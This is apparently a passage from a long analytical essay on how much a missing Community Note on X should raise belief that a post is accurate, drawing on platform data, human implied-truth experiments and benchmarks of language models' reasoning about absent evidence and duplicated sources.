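Estimates of raters' politics don't settle the matter either. Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes*, estimated the leanings of people who had rated notes in the same sample. On a scale from −1 (Democratic) to 1 (Republican), the average was −0.08, although the most active tenth were more polarised and leaned Republican. The scale treats a Helpful rating on a critical note as opposition to the post author's party. A rater who called every note helpful would give 60% of those ratings to notes on Republican posts and so score −0.2. The slight Democratic average could therefore reflect which notes people were rating rather than their politics.

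Deleted posts could also distort the comparison. Among live American posts with a proposed note, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found a displayed note on 12.9% of those by right-leaning authors and 8.3% of those by left-leaning ones. They warn that left-leaning authors may be more likely to delete posts that get a displayed note. Overall, authors deleted 33.4% of posts with a displayed note and 15.1% of the others. For deletion to explain the whole gap, left-leaning authors would have had to delete about half of their posts with displayed notes, and right-leaning authors only about a fifth. This calculation assumes both groups deleted their other posts equally often. A difference that large seems unlikely, but a smaller one could explain part of the gap.

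On balance, the evidence favours a real difference in what Republicans and Democrats share, but it doesn't show that the difference is 2.3 to one.

### Why flag counts cannot decide

Let q be the share of a party's posts that are false, and s the coverage of those false posts. If the two parties post equally often and contributors never flag an accurate post, then:

flag ratio = (q_R / q_D) × (s_R / s_D)

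R stands for Republicans and D for Democrats. The notes data gives only the left side of the equation, and many combinations of values on the right produce 2.3. Splitting the ratio into 1.50 for writing notes and 1.54 for displaying them doesn't help, because both stages depend on q as well as s. Contributors may write more notes on one party's posts because more of those posts are false or because they check those posts more closely. Raters may approve more of those notes because more of the notes are correct or because their subjects are less divisive.

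The following table compares two hypothetical scenarios. In the first, 20% of Republican posts and 8.7% of Democratic posts are false, and X corrects 5% of each party's false posts. In the second, 10% of each party's posts are false, but X corrects 11.5% of the false Republican posts and 5% of the false Democratic ones.

| World | Party | Flagged posts per 1,000 | Accurate before looking for a note | Accurate if there is no note |
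|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing differs | Republican | 10 | 80% | 80.8% |
| Sharing differs | Democratic | 4.35 | 91.3% | 91.7% |
| Coverage differs | Republican | 11.5 | 90% | 91.0% |
| Coverage differs | Democratic | 5 | 90% | 90.5% |

The flag ratio is 2.3 in both worlds. The absence of a note raises the probability that a post is accurate by at most about one percentage point, while the starting rates in the first world are more than eleven points apart. A model that got the starting rate wrong by that much could not correct the error by interpreting the missing note perfectly.

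Which party's uncorrected posts are more likely to be accurate also differs between the two worlds. If the parties differ in how often they share false posts, a Republican post without a note is about eleven percentage points less likely to be accurate than a Democratic one. If they differ instead in how often their false posts get notes, it is half a point more likely to be accurate, because notes have taken a larger share of the false Republican posts out of the uncorrected group. To find out which world is closer to reality, someone would have to sample posts from both parties and check them without using notes.

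### Differences between subjects

X corrects divisive subjects less often because of how the bridging algorithm works. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti inferred people's political positions in 13 countries from the members of parliament they follow, then compared those positions with the algorithm's spectrum of opinion. In every country, the spectrum matched the main political divide. Notes are therefore least likely to pass when they concern whatever divides the country most.

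Notes about elections reached Helpful status less often than notes overall. Around the 2024 US presidential election, the rates were 6.9% for notes about the election and 14.7% for all notes in the same weeks. The gaps were smaller around the elections in Britain (8.2% against 10.9%), France (12.8% against 16.8%) and Germany (8.6% against 11.9%). Notes about scams and impersonation reached Helpful status much more often, at 39%. Raters who disagree about politics may well agree about a scam, and the algorithm counts that as agreement across a divide.

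These are shares of notes, so they don't measure coverage. Wack and Warren come closer by sorting the posts that people had asked Grok about into topics by keyword. The share of posts with a displayed note ranged from 1.9% for sports to 5.1% for technology. These figures combine true and false posts, which the next table separates by Grok's verdict.

| Topic | Displayed note, judged false | Displayed note, judged true | A claim at 50% with no note moves to |
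|---|---|---|---|
| Sports | 4.6% | 0.9% | 51.0% |
| Politics and government | 5.5% | 1.3% | 51.1% |
| War and geopolitics | 6.8% | 1.1% | 51.5% |
| Health and medicine | 8.4% | 3.3% | 51.4% |
| Technology and AI | 10.0% | 3.8% | 51.7% |
| Entertainment and culture | 9.1% | 0.7% | 52.2% |

Technology has the highest coverage, but the absence of a note is slightly stronger evidence of accuracy for entertainment posts, where X seldom displayed a note on a post that Grok judged true. The sports figure is probably based on about fifteen corrected posts, and the entertainment sample was even smaller, so the exact ranking of topics isn't reliable.

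Contributors had written a note on 20.2% of political posts, compared with 15.6% of all posts in the sample, but X displayed a note on only about one in seven of the political posts with a written note, compared with one in three for technology. Among posts on which users had requested a note, however, *Request a Note* found that political ones had 28.6% lower odds of getting any note. Users may request notes on political posts they merely dislike, and contributors may then find nothing to correct.

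A missing note is therefore particularly weak evidence of accuracy during an election, when people have the most reason to ask whether a political claim is true. But whatever the topic, a missing note raises the probability that a claim in the table is true by at most 2.2 percentage points.

### Differences between countries

The number of notes varies much more between countries than between topics. Science Feedback counted the notes X published in various European languages between 1 January and 7 November 2024, then divided each count by the number of X users in the country where that language is mainly spoken. Danish had 2.44 notes per 1,000 users, German 1.17, Polish 0.83, Greek 0.13 and Hungarian 0.08, a 32-fold gap between the highest and lowest.

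The method may account for some of the gap. The count excludes English notes, which matter more in some countries than in others, and the language software may have mistaken some Norwegian notes for Danish ones. Fewer notes per user also doesn't have to mean that a smaller share of false posts gets corrected, since Hungarians might see fewer false posts, but they would have to see 32 times fewer per user to cancel out the gap.

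Suppose, for illustration, that X corrects 20% of false posts in Danish and that Hungarian has just as many false posts per user. X would then correct about 0.6% of false posts in Hungarian. If no true posts received notes, the absence of a note would raise the probability that a Danish claim is true from 50% to 55.6%, and that a Hungarian claim is true from 50% to 50.2%. The actual Danish rate is probably below 20%, since Science Feedback found notes on only 86 of 894 posts (9.6%) that fact-checkers had identified as misinformation across 22 European countries.

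Bouchaud and Ramaciotti used a different measure and found a narrower range. Among posts with at least one proposed note, the share with a displayed note ranged from 11.1% in Argentina to 29.0% in Turkey. This share isn't coverage either, so Turkey's figure doesn't show that X corrects more falsehoods there. A model can identify a post's language more easily than it can guess the author's party.

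### Whether a model should adjust for an author's party

The case for adjusting for party is that it makes the model's estimates more accurate across many posts. In the invented example where 20% of Republican posts and 8.7% of Democratic posts are false, a model that ignores party would start by giving every post about an 86% chance of being true, which is nearly six points too high for Republicans and six too low for Democrats. Someone who cares only about getting the most answers right would say the model should use any information that predicts accuracy, including party.

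However, knowing the poster's party would improve the estimates only slightly, even if Republicans shared more than twice as many falsehoods as Democrats. We can measure error as the average squared distance between each estimate and the truth, counting an accurate post as 1 and a false one as 0. With equal numbers of posts from each party, the error is 0.123 if the model ignores party and 0.120 if it uses party, a reduction of less than 3%.

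But the adjustment would be unfair to individual posts. In the same example, 800 of every 1,000 Republican posts are accurate, and the adjustment would lower the model's estimate for all of them because of what other people had posted. The model would also often have to guess the author's party, since *Request a Note* obtained partisan scores for only 45.8% of authors. The flag ratio also varies between health and the economy, which suggests that one adjustment wouldn't suit every subject.

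Another objection to adjusting for party is that it would not be politically neutral. People in both parties use these models, and if a model rated one party's posts as less credible from the start, that party's supporters would have good reason to distrust it, even when it was right. An advocate of adjustment could reply that ignoring a real difference also favours a side, because it overrates the accuracy of posts from the party that shares more falsehoods.

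Much of this conflict disappears if the model can examine the claim itself. Party is a rough proxy for more direct evidence of whether a post is true, such as the quality of its source, and should add little once the model has checked that evidence. Applying the same test to every claim can still produce unequal results. Mosleh, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions*, studied 9,000 politically active Twitter users during the 2020 US election and found that Twitter was substantially more likely to suspend conservative, pro-Trump users. They argue that even unbiased policies could have this effect if one side shares more misinformation. Similarly, a model that never considered party could still reject more Republican posts than Democratic ones, and that difference alone wouldn't show bias.

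## How people and language models respond to missing corrections

Wack and Warren's figures justify raising the probability that a claim is true from 50% to 51.4% when it has no note on X. People and language models may respond much more strongly than that, or not at all. Psychologists have measured how people react when a headline lacks a warning that other headlines carry. Research on models is less direct, testing whether they detect omissions, whether they can tell a complete source from an incomplete one, and whether what they identify about a source affects their answers.

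### The implied truth effect

When some false headlines carry warnings, people find headlines without warnings slightly more believable. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) named this effect and measured it in two experiments in *The Implied Truth Effect*. They attribute it to the ambiguity of a missing warning, which may mean that fact-checkers haven't examined the headline or that they examined it and found nothing wrong. By Bayes' rule, the second possibility justifies some rise in confidence, and David Rand, a co-author, calls the inference "actually perfectly rational" in MIT News' *The catch to putting warning labels on fake news*.

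In the first experiment, in summer 2017, 5,271 Americans rated the accuracy of 24 political headlines, half of them false. They were recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small paid tasks. One group saw no warnings, and the other saw a "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers" tag on six of the twelve false headlines. Facebook was using a similar tag at the time.

On a scale from 0 to 1, the tag lowered the average rating of false headlines from 0.220 to 0.187. Ratings of untagged headlines rose from 0.220 to 0.229 for false ones and from 0.530 to 0.542 for true ones. The overall rise was 0.011, about a third of the drop that the tag caused. The rise was about the same for true and false headlines, so the missing tag didn't help people tell them apart.

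In the second experiment, in February 2019, researchers asked 1,568 people who share political content online whether they would consider sharing each of 32 headlines. The warning was now a red "FALSE" stamp on 12 of the 16 false headlines, and the instructions said fact-checkers had checked 75% of the headlines. A third group also saw a "TRUE" stamp on 12 of the 16 true ones.

| Headline | No stamps | "FALSE" stamps only | "FALSE" and "TRUE" stamps |
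|---|---|---|---|
| False, stamped | – | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| False, unstamped | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| True, unstamped | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |
| True, stamped | – | – | 46.0% |

When only "FALSE" stamps were used, people were more willing to share unstamped headlines, including false ones, than when there were no stamps. At the end, 38.3% of this group said they thought fact-checkers had verified the unstamped headlines. When true headlines could also be stamped "TRUE", only 16.0% thought so, and people were slightly less willing to share unstamped headlines than when there were no stamps. X never displays notes that call a post accurate, so its users have no equivalent of the "TRUE" stamps that removed the effect.

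People could reasonably have responded more strongly than they did. In the first experiment, 12 of the 18 untagged headlines were true, so someone who knew only these proportions should have raised their estimate from 50% to 67%. In the group that saw only "FALSE" stamps, 16 of the 20 unstamped headlines were true, which would justify an estimate of 80%. But participants in the first experiment didn't know the proportions, and everyone could also judge the headlines themselves.

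On X, where notes cover about 7% of false posts, the justified rise is only 1.4 points. A reader who responded to missing notes as weakly as people in the first experiment responded to missing tags would be only slightly wrong. Readers could make a larger error by assuming that notes cover far more false posts than they do.

Even a small response to missing corrections could leave people believing more falsehoods overall. Pennycook and colleagues estimate that if fact-checkers tag fewer than a third of false headlines, the tags make false news more credible on average, because small gains on many untagged headlines outweigh larger losses on a few tagged ones. The break-even point is about 32% based on their sharing figures (6.4 / (6.4 + 13.7)) and about 26% based on their accuracy ratings. Coverage on X is far below both. But Pennycook and colleagues note that the effect may be smaller when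 people believe most headlines go unchecked, and neither experiment tested coverage as low as 7%.

### Other tests of missing labels

*Real Solutions for Fake News?* (Clayton, Blair and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar experiment from May 2017. The researchers recruited 2,994 people and showed most of them six false headlines and three true ones. Some participants saw a "Disputed" or "Rated false" tag on four of the false headlines. The tags had no statistically significant effect on belief in the untagged headlines.

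The findings of Clayton and colleagues and Pennycook and colleagues barely conflict. In Clayton and colleagues' experiment, people rated untagged false headlines 0.02 points higher on a four-point scale when the other tags read "Disputed" and 0.04 points higher when they read "Rated false". The effect that Pennycook and colleagues found is about 0.03 points on the same scale. Clayton and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment wasn't precise enough to detect an effect of that size.

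They also found that a warning can reduce belief in true news. Before the headlines, some participants saw general advice on spotting misleading articles, modelled on a message from Facebook. It lowered ratings of false headlines by 0.08 points and ratings of true ones by 0.12. Tags on particular headlines didn't lower belief in true headlines. When people saw "Rated false" tags as well as the general advice, the advice no longer reduced belief in true headlines, perhaps because the tags gave them more specific information.

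Labels on AI-generated images may have a similar side effect. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes an experiment in which such labels reduced belief in false claims illustrated with generated images. But participants also became more inclined to believe false claims with unlabelled, human-made images, and more sceptical of true claims with labelled ones.

Less is known about missing warnings from a crowd. *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* (2024) found that warnings reduced trust in false posts whether they were attributed to other social media users, fact-checkers, the platform or an AI tool. However, in each group with warnings, every false post had one. Any post without a warning was therefore true, so the experiment couldn't show how people treat a false post that the crowd has missed. *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers* (Martel and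 Rand, 2024) pooled 21 experiments with 14,133 participants, which also labelled a high proportion of the false posts.

In *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media*, Drolsbach, Solovev and Pröllochs showed 36 posts to 1,810 Americans and found that people trusted community notes more than simple flags that gave no explanation. People may therefore read more into a missing note than into a missing flag, but this is a guess, because the study measured trust in corrections that were present.

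Experience with accurate labels could also mislead people. In *People adhere to content warning labels even when they are wrong*, Horne and Nevo (2025) ran three experiments with 1,313 participants and found that people relied on warning labels even when the researchers had put them on the wrong headlines. They attribute this to a habit that usually works, because most labels people see are correct. Readers can learn from experience that displayed notes are mostly right, but learning how many false posts have no note is much harder, because readers seldom find out which of the uncorrected posts they read were false.

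### Whether models notice omissions

A model can't draw conclusions from a missing note unless it detects that the note is missing. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested a simple version of this ability using poems, number sequences and sets of changes to computer code. It gave 14 models each original document and a copy with about a tenth of the lines or numbers removed, then asked which ones were missing.

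The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 71.2% on a measure that penalises both missed omissions and false alarms. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 69.6%. Lines added to the poems were much easier to find than lines removed from them, and all three models tested on added lines scored nearly 99.5%. Models have improved greatly since then, so these scores are mainly of historical interest.

The models' scores rose by 35.7% on average when a placeholder marked each gap. Fu and colleagues suspect that this is because a gap leaves no text for a model's attention mechanism to attend to. A retrieved post without a note likewise contains nothing to mark the note's absence. The model's task is also harder in one respect, because it has no annotated original to compare with the post. It needs information that X displays notes and that this copy could have included one.

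Failing to notice that a post has no note does little harm, because the absence of a note justifies only a small change in belief about the post's accuracy. Misjudging what that absence means could be far more harmful.

### Telling complete sources from incomplete ones

In August 2026, *When Absence Is Evidence* introduced CROWN-QA, a benchmark that tests whether models can identify when a missing item justifies the answer "no". One question asks whether any paper at a conference had a title containing the phrase "calibrated retrieval". The model receives a list of titles, none of which contains the phrase. The answer is "no" if the list is the official index for the whole conference, but "unknown" if it is the top 20 results of a keyword search or the official index for the main track alone.

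The main part of the benchmark is 2,500 pairs of invented examples about subjects such as student records, grant rules and medical contraindications. Both members of a pair have the same question and the same facts, and the item asked about is missing from both. Only the description of the source differs. In one member the source covers everything the question asks about, and in the other it doesn't. A model that always answers "no" or always answers "unknown" gets half the examples right, but never both members of a pair.

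Byoungjae Min and his co-authors tested Qwen3.5-9B, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemma-4-12B. Without guidance, Qwen wrongly answered "no" in 37% of the cases where the source was incomplete, Haiku in 41% and Gemma in 76%. All three made this error, called over-closure, more often than the opposite error, under-closure, which is answering "unknown" when the source is complete. Qwen got both members right in 43% of pairs, Haiku in 48% and Gemma in 23%, compared with the 25% expected from tossing a coin for each answer.

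These models are small, and much stronger ones are available, so their error rates don't describe the best current systems. Small models still matter because developers often use them for cheap, high-volume work such as reading search results.

The models had the most trouble with sources whose incompleteness was only implied. Some pairs stated outright whether the list was complete, some used a paraphrase such as "the official registry of all" items of a kind, and others required the model to infer it from the type of source. When the prompt explained the rule and asked for step-by-step reasoning, the models got both members right in 95–100% of the explicit pairs and 97–99% of the paraphrased pairs, but only 6–15% of the implied pairs.

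Nearly all the errors were on the incomplete sources. Across the four main ways of prompting, the models were right about 82–100% of the implicitly complete sources but only 0–28% of the implicitly incomplete ones. They seem to have treated almost any list as complete unless something in the text indicated otherwise. The phrase "top-20 keyword-search results" has no such indication, so a reader has to know that this kind of search leaves things out.

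Another test points to the same difficulty. The researchers asked each model to write down what the question covered, what the source covered, and whether the source was sufficient. When the final answer was wrong, the first mistake was most often in describing what the source covered. This was true of 45% of Haiku's wrong answers, 50% of Qwen's and 72% of Gemma's.

Instructions helped, but they often reduced one error while increasing the other. Each cell in the table shows the over-closure rate first and the under-closure rate second.

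| Instructions | Qwen3.5-9B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.2% / 21.6% | 40.8% / 11.8% | 76.0% / 0.9% |
| The rule | 26.9% / 13.2% | 13.3% / 19.6% | 44.6% / 5.4% |
| The rule, with step-by-step reasoning | 27.9% / 4.4% | 12.4% / 7.8% | 24.8% / 4.9% |
| The rule, with "unknown" as the default | 13.0% / 30.6% | 12.1% / 21.7% | 31.0% / 6.8% |
| The rule, with a second look at the answer | 8.8% / 42.3% | 16.6% / 13.1% | 51.8% / 2.0% |

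The rule alone reduced both of Qwen's errors, so reducing one error didn't always increase the other. But when instructed to take a second look, Qwen rejected most of the incomplete sources and 42% of the complete ones. The same instruction made Gemma more prone to over-closure than the rule alone did.

The pattern persisted in another 533 sets of questions about real conference proceedings and drug labels. For the proceedings, Haiku with the rule and step-by-step reasoning correctly answered "unknown" 98.1% of the time when it had a complete index for only one of the two collections in the question. With partial lists of titles from both collections, it did so only 27.8% of the time. For Gemma, the figures were 93.6% and 3.4%. Qwen did better on the partial lists, at 66.5%, but with the rule alone it answered "unknown" to every question about the proceedings, even when it had the complete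 indexes.

A retrieved post is among the hardest sources for a model to assess. The model can't learn from the post's text how few false posts get notes, or that the retrieval software may have dropped a note. It has to consider both without being prompted, and so judge for itself whether Goldberg's coverage condition holds.

### Recognising a cue and acting on it

A model that can identify missing notes as weak evidence may still treat them as strong evidence. *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, October 2026) compares what 13 models recognise about a source with what affects their choices. In the basic set-up, two sources disagree about a fact, and the model learns how often each source's earlier reports were right. The researchers ask the model which source has the better record and, in a separate request, which answer it supports. They then swap the two records and ask again.

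If a model relies on the records, its choice should follow the better one. The table shows how often six of the models identified the better record and how far the exchange shifted their choices. The last column shows how much their responses depended on whether the reports rested on independent evidence.

| Model | Identified the better record | Shift when records were exchanged | Effect of independent evidence |
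|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 points | 0.4 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 points | 70.2 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 points | 55.0 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 points | 18.3 points |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 points | 26.9 points |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 points | 0.7 points |

All six models could tell which source was more reliable, but this made no difference to Qwen3.8-27B's choices and completely determined GPT-6 Sol's. Ability alone doesn't explain the gap, since GPT-5.4 seldom followed the records but responded strongly to whether the evidence was independent, which GPT-6 Sol almost ignored. The order of the text also affected some models' choices, though it has no bearing on which source is right. It shifted Qwen3.5-27B's choices by 44 points.

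GPT-6 Sol had to choose one answer, so even a slight preference for the source with the better record could have reversed every choice and produced the 100-point shift. A missing note justifies such a small change in confidence that it should rarely reverse a verdict. If a model's true-or-false verdicts stay the same whether or not it is told that a note is missing, it may be weighing the absence correctly or ignoring it, and only its stated probabilities could distinguish the two.

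The independence result is also relevant to notes. Suppose a search returns ten posts making the same claim, none with a note. If all ten copied one original, or if the retrieval software strips notes from everything it returns, the ten missing notes have a common cause and provide little more evidence than one would. A model that overlooks this could count the same negligible evidence ten times and treat the total as substantial.

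Instructions can change how a model uses a cue. Zhang and colleagues gave three Qwen models the same evidence in a structured record, then added a principle for weighing it. In the two larger models, the principle increased the effect of the sources' track records by 39.2 and 47.2 points over the structured record alone. The smallest, with 9 billion parameters, showed no comparable change. Some models may therefore need to be told how much weight to give a missing note, as well as how few false posts get one.

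Two other experiments found a similar gap between checking evidence and using it. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, gave six models claims with statistically impossible figures, such as a margin of error far too narrow for the sample size. When the models reviewed a claim on its own, they usually found the flaw in the customer retention example but rarely in the advertising one. When the claim was one of four conflicting messages in a workplace discussion, the impossible figures increased its influence about 74% as much as valid figures did.

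In one case, most sources put customer retention at about 82%, while an analyst put it at 49% with an impossibly narrow range. Claude Sonnet 4.5 described the range as suspicious in its reasoning, but still gave the analyst significant weight and estimated 52–55%. Prompts that asked for statistical checks made some models rely less on the impossible figures, but also less on valid ones. With a checklist of the exact flaws to look for, Claude Opus 4.5's reliance on the analyst fell by 0.39 when the figures were impossible and by 0.18 when they were sound, on a scale where 1 means full reliance. The checklist therefore helped the model tell flawed figures from sound ones, but also lowered its reliance on the analyst in both cases. General advice similarly made the people whom Clayton and colleagues studied trust accurate information less.

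In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, Kawada and Kellis (2026) asked twelve models to judge proposed answers, and in separate trials gave them the same answers as outside evidence while they solved the problem. On a set of logic problems, the models adopted 93–100% of the wrong answers that they had correctly rejected when asked to check them.

### From these experiments to missing notes

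A limited search found no experiment that varies only whether a post has a note and measures how strongly a model believes the claim. Existing studies suggest that models are more likely to make some mistakes than others, but they can't show how often models make them with real posts.

Over-closure is the most worrying of these mistakes. If a model assumed that X corrected 90% of false posts, the absence of a note would raise its estimate that a claim is true from 50% to 91%. CROWN-QA weights over-closure and under-closure equally, but over-closure does far more harm when the missing information is a note. An instruction that makes a model too cautious about missing notes could therefore still improve its answers.

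The benchmark's questions also differ from the ones people ask about posts. CROWN-QA's questions are directly about the missing item, which draws attention to its absence. A user who asks whether a post is true may never mention notes, and the model's answer may not take them into account. The model may also have a lot of information about the claim from training, or find other sources, whereas the benchmark's invented examples provide only the list. For both reasons, models may rely less on a missing note than their CROWN-QA scores suggest.

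Inferring from a missing note that a post is accurate takes an extra step. The model might first infer that contributors found no fault with the post, which would be over-closure, and then that the post is therefore accurate. Even a complete record of displayed notes wouldn't justify the second inference, because X withholds many sound notes. CROWN-QA tests only the judgement about completeness, so a model could score perfectly on it and still trust uncorrected posts too much.

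Asking a model what a missing note means also wouldn't show how it judges posts without notes. It could correctly answer that most false posts never get a note and still rate the next uncorrected post as more credible than it should.

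## How a model should weigh a post without a note

A model that retrieves a post without a note could ignore the note's absence, count it as evidence of accuracy by default, count it only where note coverage is high, or multiply the odds that the post is accurate by a ratio measured for that platform, topic and post age.

### Four policies

Ignoring the absence of a note causes very little error on X. By Wack and Warren's figures, a claim with a 50% chance of being true should rise to 51.4% if it has no note, so a model that leaves it at 50% is 1.4 percentage points too low. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, describe a search system that also ignores silence. It looks for an answer in each source separately, then takes a vote weighted by its estimate of each source's reliability. If a source has nothing relevant,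 the system records "I don't know" and leaves that response out of both the vote and the reliability estimate. This was correct in their benchmark because each source had a 60% chance of covering a question, whatever the right answer was. Ignoring silence would be a serious mistake on a platform that corrected most false posts.

Treating a missing note as evidence of accuracy moves a model's estimate in the right direction wherever contributors flag false posts more often than accurate ones, but it doesn't determine how far the estimate should move. A model that doubles the odds whenever it sees no note would raise a claim from 50% to 66.7%, even on a website where nobody could have attached a correction. On X, doubling the odds adds more than a hundred times as much squared error as ignoring the missing note.

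A more cautious model would treat a missing correction as evidence of accuracy only where it knows coverage is high. This works well for something like a regulator's complete list of recalled products, where a missing entry is strong evidence that a product hasn't been recalled. It almost never applies on social media, since the highest coverage in any of the samples of false posts was a little over 20%. Even where coverage is high, a missing note isn't evidence of accuracy if accurate posts get notes just as often.

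Multiplying the odds by a measured ratio gives the right answer in all these cases if the measurements are accurate, but few measurements exist. The best ones cover two months on one platform and rely on Grok's verdicts. Some topics have little data (only 441 posts were about entertainment), and no published rates combine topic, popularity and age.

The table shows the probability each policy would assign to a claim that starts at 50%. The last column is for an invented platform that never flags accurate posts.

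| Policy | Website without notes | X post, months old | Platform correcting 90% of false posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore silence | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Double the odds by default | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Count silence only if coverage exceeds 50% | 50% | 50% | 90.9% |
| Use the measured ratio | 50% | 51.4% | 90.9% |

Using the measured ratio is the best policy, but on X it gives nearly the same result as ignoring missing notes. A developer without the figures can ignore missing notes there and lose very little.

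### Applying a measured ratio

The procedure has six steps:

1. Check that the page could carry a note, and that the retrieval software would have kept it.
2. Find out how old the post was when the software copied it.
3. Look up the coverage and false-flag rate for that platform and topic, and the share of eventual notes that the platform displays by that age.
4. Multiply the odds by (1 − f × share displayed) / (1 − s × share displayed).
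5. If any of this information is missing, use a ratio of 1.
6. Examine the source and look for independent evidence.

The model should not consider the author's party in the third step, because doing so adds little once the model has checked the claim and penalises accurate posts for what other people have shared.

Strictly, a model that lacks some of this information should average over the possibilities instead of using a ratio of 1. If there is an even chance that the software strips all notes, for example, the average ratio for an old X post is 1.028, which raises a claim's probability from 50% to 50.7%. Using 1 is simpler and changes the estimate by less than a percentage point.

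Suppose a post on X says that a supermarket chain is about to close 200 shops. The model fetches the live post 15 hours after it went up, using software that its developer has tested and found to keep displayed notes. There is no note. Among the posts about the economy and business that Wack and Warren studied, X displayed a critical note on 7.1% of those Grok judged false and 1.1% of those it judged true. About half of eventual notes are on display after 15 hours, so the ratio is:

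(1 − 0.011 × 0.5) / (1 − 0.071 × 0.5) = 0.9945 / 0.9645 = 1.031

If the model had thought the claim 30% likely, it should now think it 30.6% likely. Suppose it then finds a company statement listing 12 closures, and such a statement is ten times as likely if the claim about 200 shops is false as if it is true. The probability falls to 4.2%, compared with 4.1% if the model had ignored the missing note.

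Software should do this arithmetic, because models may be poor at making such fine adjustments themselves. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models by asking them questions with numerical answers, telling them that a named news site gave a different answer, and asking again. The size of the models' changes barely correlated with the site's reliability (0.03) or its popularity (0.07). Newer and larger models were no better at favouring reliable sites, although the newest model tested was GPT-5, which later models have surpassed. Asking the models to rate the site first helped, but their changes then correlated much more with their own ratings (0.46) than with the site's measured reliability (0.09).

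### What withheld notes add

A developer can use X's public data to separate posts that nobody challenged from posts with a note that X didn't display. The table uses how often contributors wrote critical notes on the posts in Wack and Warren's sample, and how often X displayed those notes.

| Critical notes on the post | Per 1,000 accurate posts | Per 1,000 false posts | A claim at 50% moves to |
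|---|---|---|---|
| None written | 900 | 746 | 54.7% |
| Written, but none displayed | 84.5 | 184.1 | 31% |
| At least one displayed | 15.5 | 69.9 | 18% |

A withheld note is informative because contributors choose which posts to write about, and they write critical notes mostly on false ones. Knowing only that someone had written such a note would lower the probability that the post is accurate from 50% to 28%. Learning that X hadn't displayed the note would raise that probability only to 31%.

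A flat 50% estimate has an average squared error of 0.250. Seeing only displayed notes would reduce this to 0.245, while using all three categories would reduce it to 0.239, which is still a small improvement but more than twice as large. Using all three categories would also provide information sooner. Among posts that ever received a note, 45.5% had one before anyone asked Grok about them, but only 5.7% of the posts with a displayed note had it on display by then. A developer would need a recent copy of the data to benefit from this.

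Contributors wrote notes calling a post "not misleading" slightly more often on false posts than on true ones, so finding such a note should lower a model's estimate that the post is accurate from 50% to about 43%. A model that took the note at face value would raise its estimate instead.

A serious objection to using withheld notes at all is that marking a post down for a note X never displayed gives a single contributor the influence that the bridging algorithm was meant to deny. Grok rated nearly a third of the posts with withheld critical notes as accurate. Withheld notes would also become weaker evidence if people knew that models used them. Anyone eligible to write notes could attach them to accurate posts they disliked, and once accurate posts received as many critical notes as false ones, the fact that someone had written a note would no longer be evidence against a post.

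A model can avoid most of this problem by using a withheld note as a lead. The note normally links to a source, which the model can open and evaluate. The model can cite the source directly if it is good, and should otherwise disregard the note. When the model mentions the note to a user, it should say that a contributor proposed it and that X has not displayed it.

### Ten copies of one claim

A search may return ten posts making the same claim, none with a note. If the model multiplied the odds by 1.058 for each post, a claim at 50% would rise to 63.7%. That would be correct only if each post had an independent chance of being corrected. Kawada and Kellis derive the general rule that a rational reader adds the evidence from independent messages but gives no weight to a second message that is perfectly correlated with the first. Missing notes on copies of a claim fall between these two cases,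 because the posts are different but may all lack notes for the same reason, such as raters being divided on the subject or no fact-checker having written about it.

NewsGuard's sample of false posts about the 2026 midterms gives a rough idea of how strong this dependence is. It had about seven posts for each of its 27 claims, and 6.9% of the posts had notes. If every claim had seven posts and each post's chance of getting a note were independent of the others, about 39% of the claims would have had at least one note. Apparently only 15% did. At that rate, finding no note on any post that makes a claim could raise the probability that the claim is true from 50% to at most 54%.

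A model should therefore group posts that make the same claim and apply one ratio to the whole group. It is best to base that ratio on the most widely read post, since that post was the most likely to get a note. If any post in the group has a note, the model should consider it for all of them. Looking for copies is a good way to find a correction that is missing from the post the user asked about.

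Some models treat copies as separate confirmations. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) gave four models false claims about invented people. With one news report supporting each claim, two small models, Llama 3.2 and phi4, accepted 6% and 21% of the claims. With three identical reports from different outlets, they accepted 71% and 90%. Telling them that all the reports were reprints of one story made no significant difference. Given the same warning, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted none of the false claims, but it also rejected the true ones.

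*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) found a similar weakness in 13 open-weight models. The models generally preferred information from a government body to information from a social media user. When the social media information appeared twice, they all switched to it, even if both copies came from the same user. Telling the models to disregard repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original preference.

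Removing the copies before the model sees them is safer. In a simulated news stream, Metales and colleagues showed their models only one report from each group of copies. This cut the models' acceptance of copied falsehoods by 10 to 24 percentage points and their acceptance of true claims by at most 4.2 points. Recognising the copies is harder. Comparing the wording caught 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of the articles that a language model had rewritten. Comparing names, numbers and quotations caught 91% of the rewrites by phi4, but only 17% of the cases where journalists had written separate articles from the same source.

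### Evidence about the source and the claim

An account's track record can matter far more than a missing note. Hwang and colleagues collected 244 posts from an X account that shares breaking news and found that 74% were true. Their system, which checked the account's claims against Google News results, estimated 66%. Even the lower figure gives a post from the account nearly two-to-one odds of being true, whereas a missing note raises even odds only to 1.058 to one. The system judged 79.5% of the account's individual posts correctly, compared with more than 93% of claims by two politicians, because there was less to check recent news against. Cross-checking is therefore weakest for new posts, which are also the least likely to have a note yet.

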